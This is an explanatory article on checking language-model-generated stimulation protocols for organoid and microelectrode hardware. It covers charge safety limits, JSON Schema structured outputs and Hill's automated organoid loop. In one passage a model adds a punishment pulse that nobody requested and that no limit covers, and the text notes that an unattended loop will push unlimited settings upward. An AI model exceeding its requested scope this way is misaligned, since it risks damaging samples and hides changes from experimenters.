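# Checking AI-written stimulation protocols before they run on laboratory equipment

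## Stimulation hardware, its limits and the ways a generated protocol can be wrong

Stimulation hardware is laboratory equipment that delivers a controlled electrical, chemical or optical input to a sample, usually living tissue or cultured cells. A protocol specifies what the equipment delivers, where, how strongly and for how long. Experimenters used to write protocols by hand, but some now use a large language model, a program trained on text that can also produce data files and code. They need a way to catch a bad protocol before the equipment runs it.

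Hill (2025), in *Scaling Environments for Organoid Intelligence with LLM-Automated Design and Plasticity-Based Evaluation*, proposes using a language model to tune experiments on brain organoids, small clusters of neurons grown from human stem cells. The organoid sits on a microelectrode array, a grid of tiny electrodes that stimulate and record from cells, and its activity steers a "predator" along a row of eight positions towards its prey. Hill gave the model the results of three earlier runs, a hypothesis (a stronger electrical reward might work better) and a list of permitted ranges, including 0.1 to 20 microamps (µA) of current and pulses of 50 to 500 microseconds (µs). The model returned a short file in JSON, a text format made of named fields and values, that set the reward to 150 µs pulses of 8.5 µA, delivered 30 times a second. In Hill's design, a parser turns that text into numbers,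 software validates them, and the control program loads them for the next run.

Driver software then translates the settings into commands for a particular device. Hill's other worked example uses the Neuroplatform, a remotely operated organoid laboratory belonging to the Swiss company FinalSpark. Jordan, Kutter and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing*. A Python program passes the settings to the software of an electrophysiology controller, a small separate computer triggers the pulse, and a converter turns the digital value into current. The current source can deliver 10 nanoamps to 2.5 milliamps. This maximum is 125 times Hill's ceiling of 20 µA, so on such a device the ceiling holds only if something between the model and the driver enforces it.

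The file in this example is a parameter file, which is structured data that fills in the settings of a fixed program written by a person. It has no field for the number of pulses or the choice of electrodes, so the model cannot change either. A control script is the program itself and determines which commands the equipment receives and when. Hill also asked for a control script, and the model wrote a block of ten trials with up to fifteen steps each. At every step the script stimulates the organoid, counts its spikes and moves the predator. A capture triggers a reward of half a second of pulses at 40 Hz on eight electrodes, so the number of rewards depends on what the organoid does. Someone who reads the loop can work out the maximum (one reward per trial and 20 pulses per reward, so 200 reward pulses on each electrode), but a test that checks one command at a time will not find it.

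### Pulse settings and chemical doses

Neural stimulators commonly deliver biphasic pulses, in which a current is followed by one of opposite sign, meant to leave no net charge. A pulse train has five basic settings: current amplitude, the duration of each phase, frequency, train length and the electrodes that receive it. Hill's parameter file exposes three of these. A general-purpose laboratory stimulator lets the user adjust all five, with far wider ranges for amplitude and duration, as shown in the user guide to a 16-channel device, Plexon's *PlexStim Electrical Stimulator* (2021).

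| Setting | Range in Hill's prompt | Range on the PlexStim |
|--|--|--|
| Amplitude | 0.1 to 20 µA | −1000 to +1000 µA |
| Phase duration | 50 to 500 µs | 5 to 65,535 µs |
| Frequency | a field but no stated range; the model chose 30 Hz | from 0.008 Hz; the maximum depends on pulse length |
| Train length | no field | 1 to 32,767 repetitions, or endless |
| Electrodes | no field | any of 16 channels |

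The limit on one setting can depend on another. The PlexStim needs at least 5 µs between pulses, so a pulse that lasts 200 µs in total must repeat at less than 4878 Hz. Field names can also be ambiguous. Hill's "pulse_duration_us" could mean the duration of one phase or of the whole pulse, and for a pulse with three phases the two readings differ threefold. On the Neuroplatform, amplitude and duration are set separately for each phase, so changing a single number is enough to unbalance a pulse.

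The settings for chemical stimulation are flow rate, concentration, the timing of release and the cumulative dose. The Neuroplatform circulates nutrient medium at 15 microlitres a minute and can release dopamine or glutamate with ultraviolet light, which breaks open a molecular "cage" around the compound. The only chemical stimulation setting in Hill's file is a light exposure of 100 to 1000 milliseconds. The file omits the concentration of the caged compound, which also affects the dose.

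The flow rate of a solution can also affect the response. In *An organic brain-inspired platform with neurotransmitter closed-loop control, actuation and reinforcement learning*, an artificial neuron built around an organic transistor received the same 30 micromolar dopamine solution at several flow rates. Its response rose by roughly half between 0.1 and 1 millilitre a minute, although the three measurements at each point varied widely. The glutamate experiments in *When complex neuronal structures may not matter* used one-millisecond ultraviolet pulses at least 30 seconds apart, to limit light damage and keep the cells from losing their sensitivity. A protocol could keep each pulse within its limits but repeat the pulses too soon.

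### How charge does damage

Most electrical safety limits concern charge, which isn't listed directly in Hill's file. Charge per phase is current multiplied by the duration of one phase, Q = I × t. Charge density is that charge divided by the area of the electrode, D = Q / A. One microamp for one microsecond is one picocoulomb, so 20 µA for 200 µs gives 4000 picocoulombs, or 4 nanocoulombs (nC). On an electrode of 4000 square micrometres, the density is 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre (µC/cm²). If the model's 150 µs is the duration of one phase, its 8.5 µA current gives about 1.3 nC.

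Too much charge in a phase damages the electrode because the current builds up a potential at the metal surface, and beyond a certain point the reactions there no longer reverse when the current does. *Electrochemical and electrophysiological considerations for clinical high channel count neural interfaces* reports that the first of these irreversible reactions is typically the splitting of water, and that longer pulses lower the current an electrode can take. The safe voltage range is called the "water window"; outside it, according to *UV Laser‐Induced Carbon Microelectrode Arrays for Neuronal Recordings*, hydrogen and oxygen gas can form. This is a practical concern for arrays run from generated code. *From Neural Activity to Computation* (2025) reports that electrode degradation was a risk in early trials at high current or high frequency, on an array of cultured neurons that a Python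 script controlled through the manufacturer's programming interface.

If the second phase of a pulse does not cancel the charge from the first, the leftover charge amounts to a small direct current, which can change the acidity around the electrode and injure tissue. The stimulator in *Modular Current Stimulation System for Pre-clinical Studies* therefore has a capacitor in series with the electrode and discharges the electrode between pulses. The PlexStim also discharges between pulses by default, and its software displays a warning when a user loads a pulse whose phases do not cancel.

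A stimulator can deliver an unbalanced pulse even when its settings are balanced. Plexon's guide gives an example on a test circuit, with 100 µA programmed for 1000 µs in each direction. After about 600 µs, the voltage reaches the device's maximum and the current drops to zero, but the second phase runs in full. The first phase therefore delivers roughly 60 nC, and the second delivers 100 nC in the opposite direction. The automatic discharge removes the difference unless the user has switched it off. Because the settings themselves contain no error, a check would need a model of the electrode to predict the fault.

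Stimulation can also damage tissue without any such fault. In *Configuring intracortical microelectrode arrays and stimulus parameters to minimize neuron loss*, McCreery, Han and colleagues (2021) stimulated the cortex of cats with balanced pulses at 50 Hz, seven hours a day for 20 days. At 2 nC per phase, they found minimal loss of neurons. At 8 nC, they found 20 to 50 percent fewer neurons within 250 micrometres of stimulated electrodes than around unstimulated ones. Charge density made no significant difference, so they suspected prolonged overactivity of the neurons more than chemistry at the electrode.

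### The Shannon limit

The usual formula for a safe charge goes back to a 1992 paper by Robert Shannon:

log D = k − log Q

Here D is charge density in µC/cm² per phase, Q is charge in µC per phase, and the logarithms are to base 10. The product D × Q must therefore stay below 10^k, where k ranges from 1.5 to 2.0. *Stimulus waveform design for decreasing charge and increasing stimulation selectivity* sets k at 1.85, which limits the product to about 71.

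Shannon fitted the equation to damage in cat cortex under electrodes of 0.01 to 0.5 square centimetres. He offered it as a starting point for animal studies and noted that a fuller model would also need pulse rate, pulse duration, duty cycle and length of exposure. Cogan, Ludwig and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Tissue damage thresholds during therapeutic electrical stimulation* that microelectrodes, which are thousands of times smaller, do not follow the equation. For an electrode of 2000 square micrometres, one of the two sizes McCreery and colleagues used, the equation allows about 25 nC per phase at k = 1.5 and 38 nC at k = 1.85, but their cats lost neurons at 8 nC per phase.

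In *NeurostimML*, Li, Frederick and colleagues (2024) tested the equation on 385 stimulation settings from 58 published studies. About half of the settings had damaged tissue. The equation classified at most 63.9 percent of the settings correctly, and with k at 1.85 it classified about 63 to 66 percent of the damaging ones as safe. Adding two common limits, 30 µC/cm² for large electrodes and 4 nC per phase for very small ones, raised the best accuracy only to 64.7 percent. A machine-learning classifier with 13 inputs, including accumulated daily charge, reached 88 percent, but on a test set of just 77 settings. Li and colleagues excluded all studies of cells in a dish, so none of these results come from preparations like an organoid on an array.

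The formula is also conservative. *Non-clinical and Pre-clinical Testing to Demonstrate Safety of the Barostim Neo Electrode* tested an electrode with a protective iridium-oxide coating and found no tissue damage from stimulation at charge densities well above the formula's limit of roughly 90 µC/cm² for that electrode. A review titled *Overcoming failure* notes that charge beyond the recommended limits corroded platinum electrodes in the cochlea but did not kill neurons.

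Exposure complicates the 4 nC figure in the same way. Rats in *Investigating the spatial limits of somatotopic and depth-dependent sensory discrimination stimuli* received up to 20 nC per phase from a PlexStim, in trains of 208 pulses, whereas the cats received 1.26 million pulses a day. A limit on a single pulse is of little use unless the number of pulses is also fixed. A Shannon check is still useful for catching gross mistakes with large electrodes, but for microelectrodes a pass is weak evidence of safety.

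Whoever codes the formula also has to check its units. *Safety of long-term electrical peripheral nerve stimulation*, a review, prints it with both quantities in nanocoulombs but keeps k between 1.5 and 2.0. Each value is a thousand times larger in nanocoulombs than in microcoulombs, so the sum of the logarithms rises by six, and a check using that version would reject almost every useful pulse. A language model asked to write the safety check could reproduce either version.

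### Five kinds of error

The ways in which a generated protocol goes wrong fall into five groups, according to what it would take to notice them.

1. Malformed output: the model leaves out a closing bracket, and the parser cannot read the file.
2. Wrong unit or field: the model writes 20, meaning microamps, into a PlexStim waveform file, which takes nanoamps.
3. A single value out of range: the file asks for 25 µA where the ceiling is 20.
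4. Values unsafe only in combination or accumulation: 20 µA and 500 µs both lie within Hill's ranges, and together they give 10 nC per phase.
5. Permitted but wrong: the script passes every check and still does not do what the experimenter wanted, as when it stimulates an electrode whose activity it also reads as the organoid's answer.

The last example comes from Hill's sample script, which signals the predator's position by stimulating the electrode of the same number and counts spikes on electrodes 0 and 1 toward a move left. When the predator is one step left of its starting position, it is at position 1, so the script signals this to the organoid by stimulating electrode 1, which also helps decide the next move. The amplitude is no higher than elsewhere, but the experiment may simply be measuring its own stimulus.

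Unit errors are hard to catch because many of them produce values the device accepts. The 20 in the waveform file would come out as about 30 nanoamps, the nearest step the PlexStim can deliver, and the experimenter might conclude that the cells do not respond. The PlexStim also accepts its pulse rate either in hertz or as milliseconds between pulses. A model that enters zero in the repetitions field to switch a channel off would instead set it to repeat indefinitely.

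Laboratories can use several kinds of check against these errors. A schema check, often written in the JSON Schema standard, tests whether a file has the required fields and whether their values have the right types. Some model providers enforce the format during generation by constrained decoding, which blocks any next piece of text that would break it. A range check tests one parameter against a fixed minimum and maximum. A joint limit applies to a combination of parameters, such as amplitude times duration. Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025) state several joint limits for visual prostheses as formal inequalities in *Fuzzing the brain*. A restricted programming interface limits a script to a short list of commands. A dry run executes the protocol against a software model of the equipment. Human approval requires a person to read the protocol and release it. Any of these checks can block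 by default, refusing every command that nobody has explicitly allowed or that has not passed its check.

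## Schema-constrained output in commercial model interfaces

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let programmers attach a JSON Schema to a request and get back a reply that fits it. All three call this feature "structured outputs". It uses constrained decoding, which applies the schema while the model is writing, so malformed files are rare. The feature protects less consistently against wrong numbers, because that protection depends on the vendor, the software that sends the request and how the laboratory writes the schema.

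### How a schema controls the next token

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, a bracket or part of a number. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and software picks the next one according to the scores. Constrained decoding intervenes between the scoring and the choice. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe a loop that works roughly like this:

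1. Software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings of characters are valid.
2. From the text so far, it works out which tokens could still lead to a valid file.
3. It masks all the others, so that the model cannot produce them however high their scores.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and goes back to step 2. The token that ends the reply becomes available only when the file is complete.

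If a field must hold a whole number from 1 to 20, the mask allows any digit from 1 to 9 at the start. After a 1, it allows another digit or the end of the number. After a 2, it allows only a 0 or the end, and after any higher digit, only the end. The finished file parses because the mask blocks every token that would make a valid file impossible.

The mask can also hide a mistake. Suppose a model that writes one digit at a time would otherwise write 25. After it writes the 2, the mask blocks the 5, so the file may end up with 2 or 20 and look normal. Without the mask, a range check on the finished file would have reported the 25 as an error, and someone could have asked why the model produced it. Geng and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case, in which a model tries to write "89,000", the mask blocks the comma, and the model produces 890000.

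### Numeric limits at the three vendors

For stimulation hardware, the most important schema keywords are `minimum` and `maximum`, which set the allowed range for a number. According to the feature list in *JSONSchemaBench*, neither OpenAI nor Google's Gemini supported them in January 2025. Google added both on 5 November 2025, as it announced in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025). The table below shows later support, based on OpenAI's *Structured outputs* (as of 26 August 2026), Google's *Structured outputs* (as of 11 October 2026) and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* (as of 25 October 2026).

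| Schema feature | OpenAI (August 2026) | Google (October 2026) | Anthropic (October 2026) |
|--|--|--|--|
| `minimum`, `maximum` | supported, except on fine-tuned models | supported | error |
| `multipleOf` (step size) | supported, except on fine-tuned models | not on the list of supported keywords | error |
| `enum` (list of permitted values) | supported | supported | supported, but capitalisation may differ |
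| `required` | must include every field | supported; fields may be optional | supported; up to 24 optional fields |
| `additionalProperties` (extra fields) | must be false | true, false or a schema | must be false |
| Length of a list | minimum and maximum, except on fine-tuned models | minimum and maximum | only a minimum of 0 or 1 |

OpenAI's exception affects laboratories that fine-tune a model, or train it further, on their own protocols. They cannot use the numeric limits, but they get an error if the schema contains them. Google's page does not specify what happens to an unsupported keyword. According to .txt, a company that sells competing software, Gemini silently ignored such keywords in February 2026. If that is still true, a `multipleOf` in a Gemini schema has no effect and produces no warning.

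Anthropic's interface rejects numeric limits, but many programmers will never see the error because they call the model through one of the company's software libraries. Most of the helper functions in these libraries move the limits from the schema to the field's description, where the model can read them but still exceed them. Some helpers, including the recommended `parse()` function in Python and `zodOutputFormat()` in TypeScript, then check the reply against the original limits. Another TypeScript helper, `jsonSchemaOutputFormat()`, removes the limits by default and never checks the reply. A laboratory using it could set a maximum of 20 µA and receive a file with 25 µA without seeing an error. Anthropic does support lists of permitted numbers, so an `enum` of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 µA would restrict the model to those values during generation.

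Anthropic applies the same rules to tool calls, in which the model fills in the arguments of a function. A laboratory can make its equipment available to a model as a set of such functions.

### A schema for one pulse train

The schema below describes one train of biphasic pulses. Its ranges for amplitude and phase duration come from Hill's organoid prompt, and the other limits are illustrative.

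```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "amplitude_ua": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0.1, "maximum": 20},
    "phase_duration_us": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 50, "maximum": 500},
    "frequency_hz": {"type": "number", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 100},
    "pulse_count": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 200},
    "electrode": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 7},
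    "phase_order": {"type": "string",
                    "enum": ["cathodic first", "anodic first"]}
  },
  "required": ["amplitude_ua", "phase_duration_us", "frequency_hz",
               "pulse_count", "electrode", "phase_order"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

With OpenAI's or Google's interface, this schema should prevent a missing bracket, text such as "8.5 µA" where a number belongs, an amplitude of 25 µA, and a pulse count of zero, which the PlexStim would treat as endless. With Anthropic's, a later check would have to catch the 25 µA amplitude and the zero pulse count. The file has only one amplitude and one duration, so the model cannot specify an unbalanced pulse, provided the fixed program builds the second phase by reversing the first.

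A narrow range also catches some unit errors. The permitted amplitudes run from 0.1 to 20, a factor of 200. A model that confuses nanoamps with microamps is off by a factor of 1000, so if the right value lies inside the range, the wrong one must lie outside it. Smaller confusions can get through. Suppose an experimenter asks for 40 pulses of 10 µA, one every 20 milliseconds, with phases of 200 µs and the negative (cathodic) phase first, but forgets to name an electrode. A model could return this:

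```json
{
  "amplitude_ua": 10,
  "phase_duration_us": 200,
  "frequency_hz": 20,
  "pulse_count": 40,
  "electrode": 3,
  "phase_order": "cathodic first"
}
```

The file satisfies the schema. One pulse every 20 milliseconds is 50 Hz, but the model copied the 20 into a field that takes hertz, so the train lasts 2 seconds instead of 0.8. The model also invented the electrode. The schema requires that field, and the mask prevented the model from omitting it.

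Putting the unit in the field name, as in `frequency_hz`, makes the first mistake less likely and easier for a reader to spot, but no software compares the number with the name. One fixed unit per field is safer than a separate unit field, which can leave the same numerical limits applying to different units. In an OpenAI weather example, the model can select Fahrenheit or Celsius, and the temperature must lie between −130 and 130 in either case, although 130 degrees Fahrenheit is only about 54 degrees Celsius. If a model could select nanoamps or microamps under a single maximum of 20, the real limit would change a thousandfold with the unit.

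Required fields prevent a different error, in which the model omits a value and the control program uses a default or the setting from the last run. But they can also lead the model to invent a value. OpenAI warns that a model's output will tend to follow the schema even when the input does not suit it, and suggests allowing null in optional fields. If `electrode` could be null, the model could leave it empty and the control program could stop and request a value.

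The ban on extra fields keeps out settings that the program would ignore. If extra fields were allowed, a model might add `"ramp_ms": 50`, and someone reading the file would expect the current to rise gradually. The ban also keeps any mention of the ramp out of the file, so a laboratory may want to include a text field where the model can list anything the other fields can't express.

An enumeration prevents misspelled or made-up options, but Anthropic warns that a value may come back with different capitalisation, typically in a word after a space, without raising an error. A program that looks for exactly "cathodic first" and treats everything else as anodic would reverse the pulse if it received "cathodic First". The program should ignore capitalisation and reject any value it does not recognise.

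JSON Schema has no keyword for multiplying one field by another, so 20 µA for 500 µs still passes. A laboratory can approximate a joint limit with `anyOf`, which accepts a value that fits any of several alternatives. For a ceiling of 4 nC, the alternatives could be up to 8 µA with phases of up to 500 µs, or up to 20 µA with phases of up to 200 µs. This also excludes some pulses below the ceiling, such as 10 µA for 300 µs (3 nC). OpenAI and Google support both `anyOf` and numeric limits, although OpenAI does not allow `anyOf` at the top level of a schema. With Anthropic, the alternatives would have to list the permitted numbers.

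### Refusals and cut-off replies

A model may refuse a request on safety grounds, and the refusal might not match the schema. Anthropic's interface returns the refusal with the status code 200, which normally means success, and marks the reason for stopping as "refusal". A program that checks only the status code would pass the refusal to the parser. OpenAI's interface puts the refusal in a separate field.

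A reply can also reach its length limit before the file is complete. A JSON object without its closing bracket fails to parse, which is safer than having software try to repair it. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) sent answers that would not parse to a second model for reformatting, and scores on test questions improved. Repairing half a pulse file, however, can mean guessing the missing settings. A control program that blocks by default would run a file only if the reply ended normally and the file then passed a separate validator.

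### How often the output fits the schema

When OpenAI launched the feature, it reported in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* that its new model matched complex schemas 100 percent of the time in its own evaluation, compared with less than 40 percent for an older model, gpt-4-0613. Geng and colleagues ran a broader test, collecting 9,558 schemas from real software and trying most of them on six constrained-decoding systems. They recorded which schemas each system accepted and defined its compliance rate as the share of those schemas for which the resulting file passed a separate validator. The open-source systems, such as Guidance, ran with the same small Llama model, which was also tested without constraints as a baseline.

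| Schemas | System | Accepted | Valid output | Compliance rate |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Function calls | no constraint | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| | Guidance | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| | OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 100% |
| | Gemini | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| GitHub, 10 to 30 fields | no constraint | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| | Guidance | 90% | 86% | 96% |
| | OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 97% |
| | Gemini | 8% | 7% | 88% |

OpenAI and Gemini used their own models, so their rows are not directly comparable with the others. The commercial systems rejected most of the GitHub schemas, but their output usually complied with the ones they accepted. Rejection is a good way to fail in a laboratory because the programmer sees it before any file exists. A flat schema with six fields, like the one for the pulse train, is also much closer to a function call than to the harder GitHub schemas.

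It is worse if a system accepts a schema and then fails to enforce part of it. Geng and colleagues tested late 2024 versions of the open-source systems for this, using an official set of test cases in 43 categories. XGrammar let invalid files through in 38 categories, and Guidance in one. XGrammar and llama.cpp also supported limits on whole numbers but not on decimals, so a ceiling of 20 on a decimal amplitude in microamps would not have been enforced, but a ceiling of 20,000 on a whole number of nanoamps would have been. A laboratory that runs a model on its own computers can check its current version by prompting for a value outside the range.

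### Valid files with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measures validity and correctness separately. It gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the reply with a human-checked reference answer. On 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 99.97 percent of GPT-5.4's replies fitted the schema, but only 82.5 percent of its values were right, and 48.6 percent of its records had every value right. GLM-4.7 got the most values right, at 83.0 percent. On 115 meeting transcripts, no model got more than 23.7 percent of the values right.

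These figures overstate the errors because the scoring was strict. An answer of "United States" counted as wrong where the reference had "American", and so did a list with the right items in the wrong order. Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning where they could, and newer models may do better. They work for a company whose model is in the ranking, but the gap between validity and correctness appears for every model.

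Some of the errors are the kind that would matter in a parameter file. In one transcript, the target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35". Filling in a pulse-train schema from a written protocol is a similar task, since the right values are already in the text. When a model chooses new settings for an experiment, as in Hill's design, there is no reference answer, so the error rate is much harder to measure.

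Singh and colleagues then had the vendors enforce the schema during generation, testing three models on the meeting transcripts. Enforcement barely affected value accuracy, which changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points, and it did not guarantee a valid format. Validity rose by almost ten points for two Gemini models, to 95.6 and 86.9 percent, but fell from 86.9 to 80.8 percent for GPT-5.4.

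### Whether the format harms reasoning

Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that requiring a specific output format made models worse at reasoning, which matters here because choosing or converting pulse settings takes some arithmetic. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, on mathematics and word puzzles, with several wordings of each prompt. Scores usually fell as the format became stricter, although a strict format sometimes helped on classification tasks. Part of the drop came from the order of the replies. In one puzzle, every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply in JSON mode (which guarantees valid JSON but no particular schema) put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not influence the answer. GPT-4o mini, a newer model, lost much less with a full schema. It scored 91.7 percent on the mathematics problems, compared with 94.6 percent in free text, and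 gained about three points on one puzzle.

Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, disputed the result on behalf of .txt, which sells constrained decoding. According to Geng and colleagues, Kurt argued that poor prompts and badly designed schemas had caused the decline. They repeated three of the tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, mostly using Kurt's prompts. None of the four constrained systems scored below the unconstrained model. The best gained about three points on each task, for example from 80.1 to 83.8 percent on the mathematics problems.

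Later work suggests that both sides were partly right. *The Format Tax* (2026) compared ten models and four formats and traced most of the accuracy loss to the prompt that asks for the format, and only a minor part to the mask. Most open-weight models lost accuracy, while recent closed models lost almost none. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that constrained output consistently beat unconstrained output when the prompt asked for the same format that the grammar enforced, but that reasoning inside JSON could still be less accurate than free reasoning. Small models are most at risk. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that the schema itself can take up a material part of the effort for models below three billion parameters, and calls the worrying result "wrong answer, valid schema".

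The remedy is to let the model reason before the schema applies. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose a method in which the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, which switches on the mask. In *The Format Tax*, separating the reasoning from the formatting recovered most of the lost accuracy. Anthropic's interface already works this way for models that think before they answer, because it applies the grammar only to the final reply. A model can then convert a 20-millisecond period to 50 Hz before filling in `frequency_hz`.

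A laboratory that wants a record of the model's reasons can add a field for a short explanation before the settings. OpenAI and Google keep the schema's field order, but Anthropic moves required fields to the front, so its schema must mark the explanation as required, like the settings, to keep it first. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal.

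## A language model designing stimulation for brain organoids

A schema can fix the form of a parameter file, but a person still has to decide what the file should contain and which numbers to permit. Hill's organoid proposal is useful for examining those decisions because it includes both the prompts and the model's replies. An earlier version of the paper, *The Physical Basis of Prediction* (Hill, 2025), also describes the surrounding procedure.

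### The proposed loop

Hill wants organoids to learn three tasks: avoiding part of a line, catching prey and playing the video game Pong. As feedback, the organoid receives a predictable pattern of stimulation after a success and random noise after a failure. The idea comes from a theory that neural networks act to reduce surprise, so they should come to favour actions that lead to predictable input.

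The language model designs the experiments in a repeating loop:

1. Software assembles a prompt from the scientific goal, the available commands and their ranges, the organoid's current condition and a summary of earlier runs.
2. The model returns a parameter file or a Python script.
3. A parser checks the syntax and tests whether every parameter lies within preset safety limits. If not, the software logs a failure and starts the next round.
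4. The equipment runs a valid protocol on the organoid.
5. Software records the protocol, the neural response, the score and any change in the organoid's condition.
6. From time to time, the prompt gains successful examples or warnings about common failures, or the laboratory fine-tunes the model on protocols that worked.

No person approves the protocols, so the protection depends on step 3. In Hill's pseudocode, that step is a single call to `validate_protocol_script`, which returns a verdict and an error message. The paper does not show the function's code or explain how it would find the parameters in a script. Gaps in the validator would matter more over time, because the loop favours protocols that pass it and score well. If a setting has no limit and raising it improves the score, repeated rounds will tend to raise it.

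Hill seems to have tried only step 2. The paper gives a parameter file and a script as examples "from our trials", but it doesn't report any run on an organoid or how often the model's output failed validation. The prompt lists capture rates of 22, 24 and 25 percent from three earlier runs, but these figures are probably illustrative. Even if they were real, differences this small would be a poor basis for choosing new settings, because telling 22 percent from 25 by the usual statistical standards takes about 3,000 trials per setting, and Hill's sample script runs ten.

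### The Neuroplatform

Hill thanks FinalSpark for suggesting research on automation by language models, and the sample script is meant for the company's Neuroplatform. Jordan and colleagues describe the platform as having four microelectrode arrays. Each array holds four organoids about half a millimetre across, and each organoid has eight electrodes that can both stimulate and record. The organoids sit on a porous membrane with nutrient medium below and humid air above. In the best cases they have survived for 100 days.

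The system samples the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second and records a spike whenever the voltage exceeds six times the typical noise. This test depends only on the size of the voltage, so the system can record an electrical disturbance as a spike.

To stimulate an organoid, a user uploads parameters for each electrode and then sends one of 16 triggers. The defaults in FinalSpark's *NeuroPlatform Version 2* are 1 µA and 100 µs for each of two phases. The guide advises users to give both phases the same charge "if possible", because this prolongs the life of the organoid and the electrodes, but it does not say that the software rejects an unbalanced pulse. FinalSpark's *Stimulation parameter loader* describes a helper program that draws a preview of the settings and checks whether they are valid before sending them, but it does not define "valid".

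FinalSpark also relies on its users to review their parameters. Its *Good Practices Checklist for Using the NeuroPlatform* tells them to do this before they start, since mistakes are hard to confirm afterwards. In an unattended loop like Hill's, software would have to do that review.

### What the parameter prompt leaves open

Hill's prompt for the parameter file restricts the type of reward, the pulse shape, the amplitude, the pulse duration and the light exposure that releases dopamine. The model set the frequency to 30 Hz. The paper's text gives a frequency range of 5 to 100 Hz, but the prompt has none.

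The model also added a punishment pulse of 10 µA and 200 µs, which the prompt had not mentioned. This pulse carries more charge than the reward pulse, and none of the stated limits applies to it. If the schema had banned extra fields, Hill would have had to leave punishment to the fixed program or set separate limits for it.

Another problem came from the prompt, which suggests a pulse with three phases "to ensure charge balance". The model followed the suggestion. Three phases of alternating sign balance only if the middle phase carries as much charge as the outer two together. Hill's file has only one amplitude and one duration. If a control program applied them to every phase, two phases would cancel and the third would leave about 1.3 nC behind after each pulse. At 30 Hz, that is an average direct current of 38 nanoamps throughout the train. The Neuroplatform's charge-recovery step, which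 is on by default, should remove at least some of this charge.

The amplitude also rises in one step from 2 µA in the earlier electrical runs to 8.5 µA. A range check passes this increase because it doesn't compare the amplitude with the previous run's. The increase may be reasonable, since Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026), in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, found that pulses below 4 µA rarely evoked spikes in experiments on the Neuroplatform. But Jordan and colleagues changed an organoid's activity with trains of 2 µA, and observed that the current needed to evoke spikes rises as an organoid ages. Hill's sample prompt omits the organoid's age and activity, although prompts should include the organoid's condition according to the description of the loop.

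A limit on how much the stimulation can change between runs would be easy to add. If the amplitude could at most double each time, the loop would need three runs to get from 2 to 8.5 µA, and the software could check for signs of harm after each one. Smaller steps would also make the results easier to interpret. The model changed the shape, amplitude and frequency together, so a better capture rate would not show which change had helped.

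### Charge within the permitted ranges

To work out the charge density, one needs the area of an electrode. Stoppini, Heuschkel and colleagues (2024), in *Versatile micro-electrode array to monitor human iPSC derived 3D neural tissues*, describe an array from the laboratory that designed the Neuroplatform's. It has the same layout of four groups of eight electrodes, 200 micrometres apart. Each electrode is a disc 30 micrometres across with a coating of platinum black. If the Neuroplatform's electrodes are the same size, the area of a flat disc is:

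A = π × (15 µm)² ≈ 707 µm² ≈ 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ cm²

If the model's 150 µs refers to one phase, its reward pulse has a charge per phase and charge density of:

Q = 8.5 µA × 150 µs = 1.275 nC

D = 0.001275 µC ÷ (7.07 × 10⁻⁶ cm²) ≈ 180 µC/cm²

At the maximum permitted current and duration, 20 µA for 500 µs, the charge density is about 1,415 µC/cm². The table compares these pulses with others from Hill's examples and from experiments on the Neuroplatform, assuming the same electrode area for all of them.

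| Pulse | Amplitude and phase duration | Charge per phase | Charge density |
|--|--|--|--|
| 20 Hz train used by Jordan and colleagues | 2 µA, 200 µs | 0.4 nC | 57 µC/cm² |
| Reward in Hill's script | 5 µA, 200 µs | 1.0 nC | 141 µC/cm² |
| Reward in Hill's parameter file | 8.5 µA, 150 µs | 1.3 nC | 180 µC/cm² |
| Punishment in Hill's parameter file | 10 µA, 200 µs | 2.0 nC | 283 µC/cm² |
| Punishment in Hill's script | 15 µA, 200 µs | 3.0 nC | 424 µC/cm² |
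| Highest settings in the Braille encoding of Liu and colleagues | 20 µA, 300 µs | 6.0 nC | 849 µC/cm² |
| Corner of Hill's permitted ranges | 20 µA, 500 µs | 10.0 nC | 1,415 µC/cm² |

The published limits conflict. Every pulse in the table exceeds the 30 µC/cm² limit for large electrodes, but only the last two exceed the 4 nC limit for very small ones. All of them are within the Shannon equation's limit, which even at its strictest is about 15 nC for a disc of this size, but the equation is a poor guide for microelectrodes.

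The 4 nC limit is the most relevant of these, and Hill's separate ranges for amplitude and duration do not enforce it. If every permitted amplitude and duration were equally likely, about a quarter of the combinations would exceed the limit. A validator could prevent this with one extra line that multiplies amplitude by duration and rejects any product above the limit.

None of this proves that 10 nC would harm an organoid. The limits come mainly from work on living animals. Platinum black is also rough, so it has more surface area than a flat disc and can take more charge than the calculated density suggests. But Liu and colleagues describe the Neuroplatform's electrodes as stainless steel, which generally tolerates less charge than platinum. In one test, they delivered trains of five pulses at 20 µA and 150 µs, or 3 nC per phase. The organoids responded, but the researchers measured spikes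 and did not look for damage.

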